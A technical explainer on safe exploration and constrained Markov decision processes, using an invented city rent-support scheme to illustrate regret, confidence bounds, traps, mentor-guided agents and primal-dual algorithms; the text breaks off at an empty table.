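# Safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning as models of bounded experimentation

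## What does it mean to experiment within bounds?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result, and adjusts. Safe exploration is the study of agents that have to learn this way where a bad trial can hurt someone or break something. The aim is to keep the harm within a stated limit during learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring that every policy the agent runs while learning be safe, as well as the final one.

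Most of the literature deals with robots, drones and vehicles. A public agency that tries out new rules on the people it serves faces a problem with much the same structure.

### An invented example: rent support

A hypothetical city agency pays rent support to 10,000 households a month. Each month its agent assigns every household either to the current scheme or to one of several new versions, such as paying earlier in the month or paying the landlord directly. The agency scores each household's welfare from 0 to 1, and the current scheme averages 0.60. The agency measures harm by the monthly eviction rate, which is now 2.0% (200 households), and has set a limit of 2.5% (250 households).

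The agency set a separate limit on evictions instead of subtracting a penalty for each one from the welfare score, because a large enough welfare gain would then outweigh any number of evictions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a penalty needs careful tuning and still does not guarantee that the agent respects the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and that it may be unacceptable even during training.

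### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In the rent example, the state might be a household's arrears and whether it has received an eviction notice. The action is the version of the scheme, the reward is the welfare score, and the next state is the household's position a month later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so if last year's arrears affect what happens next, the state has to include them.

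A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. With a monthly discount factor γ of 0.99, welfare a year from now counts for about 89% as much as welfare today. An agent has to experiment because it doesn't know the probabilities and rewards. If it did, it could compute the best policy without trying anything.

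The simplest MDP has a single state and is called a bandit, after the slot machine. The agent's choices don't change what it faces next, so it can judge each option by its average results. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the study of bandits to the 1930s. The rent scheme becomes a bandit if the agency treats households as interchangeable and each month as a fresh start. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the model can't represent a household that falls behind on rent in March and loses its home in June.

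### Why an agent must explore, and what regret measures

Exploration means taking actions partly to learn what they do. The basic reason to explore, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, is that a learner sees only the results of the options it chooses. Suppose one new version's true average is 0.66, but the first 50 households on it happen to average 0.55. An agent that always picks whatever looks best will go back to the current scheme at 0.60 and stay there, so it will never collect the data that would correct its mistake.

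Regret measures this as the reward lost over the whole run compared with the best policy, or with another stated comparison policy. For a bandit it is Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), where μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(aₜ) is that of the option chosen in round t. If the best version averages 0.66, keeping all 10,000 households on the current scheme loses 600 welfare points a month. Moving 1,000 of them to a poor version that averages 0.56 raises that month's regret to 640. The failed trial therefore adds 40 points for the month it runs, which is small next to the 600 lost every month if the agency never experiments. Designers of learning algorithms usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

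An agent can have low cumulative regret and still have some terrible rounds. For this reason, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) separates cumulative regret from the regret of a single round, and mentions that one may want to spread the loss evenly to avoid spikes. Ordinary regret also does not measure harm, so a version with a welfare score of 0.66 and an eviction rate of 4% would have no regret. Work on constrained problems, such as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), therefore measures both the reward lost against the best policy that respects the limits and the amount by which the agent violates them.

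### Confidence bounds

An agent that must respect a limit has to allow for chance in its data. It can do this with a confidence bound, a value that the true rate lies below (or above, for a lower bound) with a stated probability. Suppose 1,000 households spend a month on a new version and 20 of them lose their homes. The estimated rate is 2.0%, well under the limit of 2.5%. But by the usual normal approximation the 95% upper bound is about 2.7%, so the agency can't yet rule out that the version breaks the limit. If the rate stayed the same, the upper bound would drop below 2.5% at roughly 2,100 households and reach about 2.2% at 10,000.

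Learning algorithms tend to use such bounds optimistically for reward, judging an option by its upper bound, which pushes the agent to try things it knows little about. For harm, they use the bounds pessimistically and assume that the worst plausible rate is the true one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in one algorithm.

An agent checks its data repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be misled. Twelve separate 95% bounds, one a month on fresh data, leave a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. Proofs in this field therefore use a stronger condition. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate stays within its margin of error at every sample size up to the end of the run. This calls for wider margins. One standard choice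 in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* is √(2 log t / n) after n trials of an option in t rounds overall, so halving the margin takes about four times as many trials. With 1,000 trials in 10,000 rounds, the margin is 0.14, which is imprecise for welfare scores and useless for an eviction rate near 0.02. For the eviction rate, the agency would need a formula that takes advantage of how rare evictions are.

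### What a safety promise has to specify

"Evictions will stay under 2.5%" sounds like a definite promise, but several quite different rules fit those words.

This leaves open when the rule applies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after the agent has settled on a policy. Among the listed algorithms that learn by live interaction under a limit on expected total cost, only one guarantees safety during training. Nearly all of those that must respect a fixed limit at every step do. The difference may not matter much for a robot that trains in a simulator, but the agency has no simulator and must learn on real tenants.

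Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, that with high probability every policy their algorithm runs satisfies the constraints. The learner must start with a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, and must know how large that margin is. The agency's current scheme, at 2.0% against a limit of 2.5%, would qualify. Without such a policy, the algorithm guarantees only that the total violation stays below a fixed amount, however long the run.

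Limits also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. A limit in expectation constrains the average over all possible outcomes. If a version's true eviction rate is 2.4%, it meets a 2.5% limit in expectation every month. Yet if evictions are independent across households, the actual count will pass 250 in about one month in four. A high-probability limit caps the chance of a bad outcome, and an "always" limit allows no bad outcomes. The agency could not honestly offer an "always" limit on the count, since bad luck could push even the current scheme past 250.

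*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a damage limit that applies to every episode can differ from one on expected damage. In its toy problem, each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. The best policy goes left exactly five times if damage must never exceed 5, but goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn if only expected damage is limited to 5. The second policy also does 5 units of damage on average, but about one episode in six does no damage and about 13% do more than ten units.

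A tight enough limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states also limits the chance of ever entering one, as Wachi and colleagues explain, because that chance can't exceed the expected number. The first limit is a cautious substitute for the second, though, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent. Stricter guarantees also usually reduce reward.

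"With high probability" can refer to luck in the world or to the risk that the agent's data have misled it. The guarantee of Li and colleagues concerns the second. With high probability, the agent never runs a policy whose *expected* cost is over the limit. An agent can achieve "zero violation" in that sense and still have the bad month in four.

A bound also depends on the span over which the agent adds up the harm. A limit can apply to each step, to each episode (one complete run of the task, such as a budget year), or to a running total across episodes. The longer the span, the more one period can make up for another. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) show that this can hide violations. Suppose each episode is a month, the limit is 250 expected evictions, and the agent runs a policy with 300 expected evictions, then one with 200. The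 violations are +50 and −50, which sum to zero. Müller and colleagues call this sum weak regret. Their strong regret counts only the positive parts, so the same two months score 50. An algorithm that alternated like this forever would look perfect on the weak measure while breaking the limit every second month. In their simulations, standard algorithms did well on the weak measure only because of such cancellations.

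Low eviction rates among some households can also offset high rates among others. If 1,000 households try a version with a 6% eviction rate and the other 9,000 stay at 2%, there are 240 evictions in total, or 2.4%, which is within the agency's 2.5% limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit was meant for the city as a whole or for each version of the scheme.

A probabilistic guarantee also needs a time limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an event with a tiny probability at any given moment becomes practically certain over a long enough period, so such guarantees usually cover a fixed number of steps. For example, a 1% chance of a breach each month becomes about a 45% chance of at least one breach over five years.

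### Where the field came from

Operations researchers developed MDPs in the 1950s and were adding constraints to them by 1970, for problems such as keeping inventory costs down while limiting shortages. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs became the standard reference. Machine-learning researchers began to study safe exploration as a separate topic in about 2012. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that existing methods assumed an agent could eventually recover from any mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that crashes. They instead required the agent to be able to return to its starting state with a set probability. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) started with mediocre but robust behaviour and improved it, in tasks ranging from parking a car to managing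 a business.

This work has produced five families of methods. A constrained MDP limits expected total harm, and the agent looks for the most rewarding policy within that limit. A shield blocks or replaces actions that a model of the environment marks as unsafe. Safe-set methods, such as the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), start from settings the operator already knows to be safe and expand only as far as the data allow. Budgeted exploration lets the agent fall behind a default policy by at most a stated amount. Conservative policy improvement uses records of past decisions and replaces the existing policy only when those records give enough confidence that the new one is no worse.

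## Can an agent avoid disaster with no prior knowledge?

All five families start from something the designer already knows, such as a model of the environment or a policy that works tolerably well. This prior knowledge is necessary because an agent that knows nothing about its environment, and can learn only by trying things, cannot guarantee that it will avoid disaster, however good its algorithm.

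### The Heaven or Hell problem

An agent may face two actions it has never tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no prior information about which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

No algorithm can solve it, as a short proof shows. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Heaven, the agent loses (1 − p)T on average over T steps. If it leads to Hell, the agent loses pT on average. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more. Regret is linear when it grows in proportion to the length of the run, and sublinear when it grows more slowly. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds.

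*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to explain traps. A trap is a state or group of states that the agent can't leave after entering. Kosoy's definition also requires that the agent lose enough reward by being stuck there to force linear regret. In the rent example, a household that loses its home and can never rent again because of its eviction record is in a trap.

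The agency seems better placed, because it can avoid Hell by leaving everyone on the current scheme, but it can still incur regret. Suppose a new version would either raise average welfare from 0.60 to 0.66 or, after a single month's trial, drive so many landlords out of the scheme for good that welfare falls to 0.30. If the version is good, the agency loses 600 points for each month it waits. If it is bad, trying it loses 3,000 points a month from then on. The agency's data look the same in both cases until the trial, so the date of the trial can't depend on which is true. Over ten years, the agency minimizes its worst-case loss by waiting 100 months, which loses 60,000 points in either case. Any other date makes one of the two losses larger, and doubling the length of the run doubles this minimum loss.

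### How learning theory gets around it

Most learning theory assumes that there are no traps. A common version of this assumption, which Moldovan and Abbeel objected to, is that the agent can get from any state to any other. They call such an environment ergodic. Other work assumes that the environment resets after each episode, which undoes any damage. In a bandit, which has no states to get stuck in, it is enough to assume that rewards are bounded, because one bad choice can then reduce the total reward by at most a fixed amount.

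A less obvious method is to change what counts as failure. Some definitions compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because all its actions are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to guarantee this kind of success in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

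Moldovan and Abbeel proposed instead that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. This requirement has to hold under the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. If someone recalled the agent at a random moment, a single return policy would have to succeed with probability at least δ. Knowing that a route back exists isn't enough, because an agent that can't tell which of two routes leads back may still get lost.

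A list of safe states and actions would not work, because the risk depends on how often the agent returns to a dangerous state. The same state and action can belong to one policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and to another that is certain to end in a state with no exit.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a map on which the agent can get home only if the puzzle has a solution. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It replaces the uncertain environment with its average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do.

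A simulated rover used this method to explore two square kilometres of Mars. With δ at 0.98, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as a rover with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.70, it reduced its uncertainty about eleven times as much as the unconstrained rover. So caution can speed up learning where traps exist. But the rover had prior knowledge from satellite measurements of the ground's height, accurate to about a quarter of a metre.

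### Why an agent that must become optimal everywhere is in danger

An agent could pursue a weaker goal than small regret, which is to eventually act optimally from whatever situation it is then in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this goal is dangerous if the agent must achieve it in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

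Cohen and colleagues call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. They prove that, for such an agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing much of its ability to act, so they call such an agent incapacitated.

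Suppose the agent has carried out some plan only nine times. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan a tenth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the guarantee of optimality covers it. An agent that stops after nine attempts never sees any difference between the two environments, and it isn't optimal in the second one because it passes up the maximum reward every time it could have tried again. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to carry out every computable plan infinitely often, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans carries even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the repeated attempts will destroy it sooner or later.

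For the rent agency, such a promise would commit the agent to stopping all payments for a year, in case this led to permanently perfect welfare, and then to trying it again.

The proof needs an assumption called "No Heaven", which says that in the real environment, no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to the maximum. Rewards may reach the maximum repeatedly, as long as they don't stay near it. Without this assumption, an agent already collecting almost the maximum could stop exploring, since no imagined alternative would be much better. Cohen and colleagues note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where the assumption fails.

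The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which may come long after any real system has stopped running. It also doesn't apply to an agent that rules out some environments in advance, or to one that stops exploring when more trials look too risky, as some Bayesian agents do. Inaccessibility can also be harmless. For example, if a city outlawed evictions and enforced the law, the agency's agent could no longer cause an eviction.

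### When caution helps and when it doesn't

An agent could instead be careful about where it explores. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a bandit in which the agent sees a case, described by a point x, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. If the agent commits, it follows a policy it learned earlier, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This policy does well at the origin, which represents a completely familiar case, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. For the agency, abstaining would mean leaving a household on the current scheme. An unfamiliar case might be a family that lives on seasonal work abroad.

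A careless first trial can have infinite expected regret. Suppose that committing pays 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of the case from the origin. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the case, could have had 0 by abstaining. Its expected regret is therefore at least

E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L·E‖x‖ − 1.

If very distant cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite, the regret is infinite too. This is a strong condition, and the same calculation gives finite regret when the average distance is finite. Still, many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, regardless of how unusual the case is.

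Caution doesn't help if every case is unfamiliar. Suppose we add the option of standing still to Heaven or Hell. In a run of T rounds, every case is at distance T from the origin, and a fair coin flip determines whether committing always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − LT. The agent learns nothing about the result until it commits. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of losing LT − 1 in that round, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing a reward of 1 in every round, so its expected regret is T/2. Both quantities grow linearly with T.

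Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret for cases that arrive independently from one fixed distribution. It abstains on any case farther than ln T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds (ln T is about 14 for a million rounds). It divides the region inside that radius into small cells and commits in each cell until it has evidence that committing there does harm, so it learns from mistakes that are bad but tolerable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no true traps, because any given loss becomes tolerable if the run is long enough.

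### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the literature by how it avoids the Heaven or Hell problem. Some papers assume that errors are recoverable, some that the agent has prior knowledge, and others that it can get outside help.

The agency can make some errors recoverable. It could, for example, keep a fund to rehouse anyone a trial made homeless, though this would not help if landlords left the scheme for good. Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to raising children, in which parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm while exploring but not its neck.

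Prior knowledge can be an exact rule for which actions are dangerous, or a policy already known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover relied on a map, while Liaw and Plaut's agent relies on having a safe way to abstain and knowing the smoothness bound L.

Outside help is another way of supplying prior knowledge. Kosoy notes that people's knowledge of danger is often partly intuitive and hard to express mathematically, so it may be easier to let the agent ask them.

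### Learning with a mentor

In this literature, a mentor is a trusted supervisor the agent can ask what to do. The mentor might be a person or an existing program, and does not have to be an expert at getting high reward.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps probabilities for the environments it might be in and the policies its mentor might be following. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it does what currently looks best. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor.

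Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap while doing what it believes is best if it has drawn the wrong conclusion from its observations.

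Kosoy closes most of that gap by also checking the actions the agent takes on its own. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. It takes an action only if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Since the mentor never enters a trap, such an action is safe, apart from a small risk that the agent has ruled out the true hypothesis. The mentor can be mediocre but must choose the best action with at least a small probability in every state. The agent's regret is then sublinear even against the best policy, so it can eventually perform far better than its mentor.

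A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for a city. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list and use pessimism instead. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world that together make up, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst result among them is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor looks likely to do much better. If the agent is pessimistic enough, with high probability it will never cause a given kind of event unless that kind of event has happened before. The designers don't have to define the event, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous, since a person may avoid a long and disastrous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them.

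Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee from a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, and also at random, less and less often. If L is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers an unprecedented event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The agent also has sublinear regret against its best mentor.

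None of this is ready to run. Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable in general, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids these heavy computations by assuming that similar states have similar answers. If the agent uses the mentor's answer for one state in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For the agency, what works for a household £400 in arrears should work for one £410 behind. But if landlords may start eviction proceedings at £405, the two households are not similar, and the agency's measure of distance has to reflect that.

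Even with this assumption, a few questions may not be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if the share of cases an agent asks about shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the range of possible cases into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With a million cases, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. If the constant is 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 120,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 2%.

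If we also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, the agent's added risk of catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero as the run gets longer. So does the share of cases in which it has to ask the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues extend this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* to agents that must also earn reward, in an MDP with infinitely many states and no resets. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it if the current state is close enough to one in which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random, to keep the learning algorithm accurate. Regret here compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point,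 so it includes the reward lost when the agent goes to Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, even if the agent then does as well as it can in Hell.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is sublinear for every n, but close to linear when n is large. The agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, or a million in a little over eight years. Leaving constants aside, it would need about 32,000 questions if a single number described each household. With ten numbers, such as income, rent, arrears and family size, it would need about 534,000, and caseworkers would be making more than half the decisions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far apart two states are, and detecting unfamiliar cases reliably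 is an open problem. They suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably, and a city agency would usually have such data.

### Who could be the mentor for a policy nobody has tried?

A caseworker who has seen many households fall two months behind on rent can say what to do about another one. But if no city has ever paid every landlord directly, nobody has comparable experience of how that would affect the rental market.

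The guarantees weaken when the best option is one that no mentor would choose. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't reach good outcomes that are beyond all its mentors. Kosoy's result requires a mentor who sometimes takes the best action, so it doesn't apply if the mentors would never choose the best version of the scheme. Results that compare the agent only with its mentor have a different weakness, because an agent that never changes anything has no regret if the caseworkers always choose the current scheme.

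A bolder mentor could approve the first trial, but would then face the choice between Heaven and Hell in the agent's place. Whether the trial was safe would depend on what the mentor knew. It would help to have results from a city with a similar housing market, or to know that the new version differed from the current scheme in one small way. Either would be prior knowledge, and only as reliable as the judgement that the two cases were alike.

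Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. The agency could still let its agent test different payment dates, where caseworkers can foresee most of what might go wrong. But it could not use a mentor to justify a city-wide trial whose effect on landlords nobody can predict.

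## How does a constrained Markov decision process limit expected harm?

Suppose the agency's caseworkers are willing to let it try a new version of the scheme. The current scheme, A, has an average welfare of 0.60 and an eviction rate of 2.0%. The new version, B, has an average welfare of 0.70, but its eviction rate of 3.0% exceeds the 2.5% limit. The agency can use a constrained MDP (CMDP) to work out how many households it can put on B while keeping the overall eviction rate within the limit.

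A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost signals c(s, a), each with a limit d. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

In the rent example, c is 1 if a household loses its home that month and 0 if it doesn't. The formula omits any harm the agency doesn't measure, and limiting the expected total doesn't determine which households are harmed.

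A computer can solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step, because the best action in one state doesn't depend on what the policy does in the others. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this method fails in a CMDP. The limit makes the best action in one state depend on what the policy does in the others. For example, whether the agency can choose B for a household two months in arrears depends on how many evictions it expects among all the other households.

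### Choosing how often to take each action

If the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the trick, which is to choose frequencies instead of a policy. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The programme is then

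maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The last line is bookkeeping: visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability with which the policy takes that action.

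In the bandit version of the rent example, the frequencies are the shares of households on each scheme. The agency maximises 0.60x_A + 0.70x_B subject to 2.0x_A + 3.0x_B ≤ 2.5 and x_A + x_B = 1. The best split is 5,000 households on each scheme, which gives an average welfare of 0.65. Putting everyone on A would give only 0.60, and putting everyone on B would break the limit. So the best policy has to assign households at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

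The best mix also uses the whole limit, so the actual count would exceed 250 by chance in nearly half of all months. An agency that wanted fewer such months would have to set a lower limit.

### The price of harm

Another way to handle the constraint is to charge for harm. The Lagrangian is the reward minus a price λ for each unit by which the cost exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

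If a share p of households is on B, and we measure evictions in percentage points, this becomes

0.60 + 0.10p − λ(2.0 + p − 2.5) = 0.60 + 0.5λ + p(0.10 − λ).

Putting everyone on B gives the highest value when the penalty on harm is below 0.10, and putting everyone on A does when it is above 0.10. The right penalty minimises this highest value. Penalties of 0.08 and 0.12 both give 0.66, while 0.10 gives 0.65, which matches the linear programme's result.

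Average welfare therefore rises at a rate of 0.10 per percentage point of evictions allowed. Over 10,000 households, that is 1,000 welfare points for 100 evictions, or 10 points each. The agency can use this rate to calculate how much welfare it gives up by keeping its limit. For example, a limit of 2.6% would allow 60% of households on B and raise average welfare by 0.01.

The penalty follows from the limit and the schemes on offer, not from a judgement about how bad eviction is. If B averaged 0.80 instead of 0.70, the penalty would double. The agency also can't choose a scheme just by fixing the penalty at 0.10 and maximising, because A, B and every mix of them would then tie.

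### One round of a primal-dual algorithm

An agent that doesn't know the right price can learn it by adjusting the policy and the price in turn. Such algorithms are called primal-dual, after the names for these two kinds of variable. In the version by Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the agent does the following in each episode:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its data.
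2. It adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracts one from their cost, so that they look attractive. If the final policy must not break the limit at all, it also tightens the limit to compensate.
3. It holds the price λ fixed and finds the policy with the highest total of r − λc. This is an ordinary MDP, which it can solve by working backwards.
4. It changes the price to λ + η(estimated cost − limit), where η is a step size, and doesn't let it fall below zero.
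5. It repeats the last two steps many times, then runs a random mixture of the resulting policies and records what happens.

Suppose the agency already knows the welfare scores and eviction rates, and η is 0.08. At a price of 0, B wins. B is half a point over the limit, so the price rises by 0.04. B wins again at 0.04 and at 0.08, which brings the price to 0.12. Now A scores 0.60 − 0.12 × 2.0 = 0.36 and B scores 0.70 − 0.12 × 3.0 = 0.34, so A wins and the price falls back to 0.08. The two schemes then alternate forever. Their average approaches the half-and-half mix, though neither scheme alone is the right answer.

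Many primal-dual algorithms cap the multiplier λ, the penalty per percentage point of expected harm, to keep it from growing too large. The cap depends on the Slater gap, the margin by which some known policy satisfies the constraints, which is half a percentage point for scheme A. At the optimal λ, no policy's reward, adjusted for harm, can exceed the optimum of 0.65. Scheme A has a reward of 0.60 and gets a credit for its unused half point, so 0.60 + 0.5λ ≤ 0.65, and λ can be at most 0.10. In general, the optimal λ is at most the difference in reward between the best allowed policy and the safe one, divided by the gap. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) replaces the cap with a term that keeps pulling λ towards zero, so the gap doesn't need to be known.

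### Soft and hard violation

In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the alternation happens inside a computer and hurts nobody. Other primal-dual algorithms run each new policy in the real world, and the agency would then have 3.0% evictions one month and 2.0% the next. Whether this breaks the limit depends on the measure. For policies π₁, …, π_K,

soft violation = max(0, Σₖ (J_c(πₖ) − d))

hard violation = Σₖ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d).

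Soft and hard violation are the same as Müller and colleagues' weak and strong measures. A year of alternating months has a soft violation of zero and a hard violation of 3 percentage points. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that if hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, soft violation does too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

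The alternating policy and the steady half-and-half mix both lead to 3,000 expected evictions a year, so hard violation is the better measure only if a bad month does damage that a good month can't make up for. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of stress on a power grid and automated anaesthesia. The agency would be in a similar position if the city's shelters could take only 250 new households a month.

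The agency could be slightly over the limit every month even if its hard violation is small. A hard violation that grows like √K over K months only means that the average excess per month shrinks towards zero.

### Staying within the limit from the first month

Algorithms that avoid violations altogether are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Among the policies whose worst plausible cost is within the limit, the agent picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Yu, Lee and colleagues describe a line of these algorithms that starts with OptPess-LP in 2021 and DOPE (Doubly Optimistic Pessimistic Exploration) in 2022 and includes their own, DOPE+.

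The cost estimate has three parts: the average cost observed so far, a margin for chance variation in that average, and another margin for errors about where actions lead. Without the last part, the agent could have the exact eviction rate for households two months in arrears and still underestimate total evictions, because it predicted that the new scheme would push fewer households into arrears than it did. But too large a margin rules out good policies, and most of the progress from OptPess-LP to DOPE+ came from making it smaller.

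In the first month no new policy can pass the test, because the agent has no data on any of them. DOPE+ and the algorithm of Li and colleagues therefore start from a strictly safe baseline policy with a known expected cost. Li and colleagues show that the agent can also estimate that cost cautiously while running the baseline.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that lets the agent try a policy before it knows the policy is safe. Let w be the upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost, α the limit and β the baseline's cost. When w is above α, the agent runs the baseline with probability (w − α)/(w − β) and the new policy otherwise. Even if the new policy is as bad as w, the expected cost is then exactly α. For scheme B, the share of households allowed is the Slater gap divided by w − β:

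| Upper bound on B's eviction rate | Households allowed on B if A is at 2.0% | Households allowed on B if A is at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
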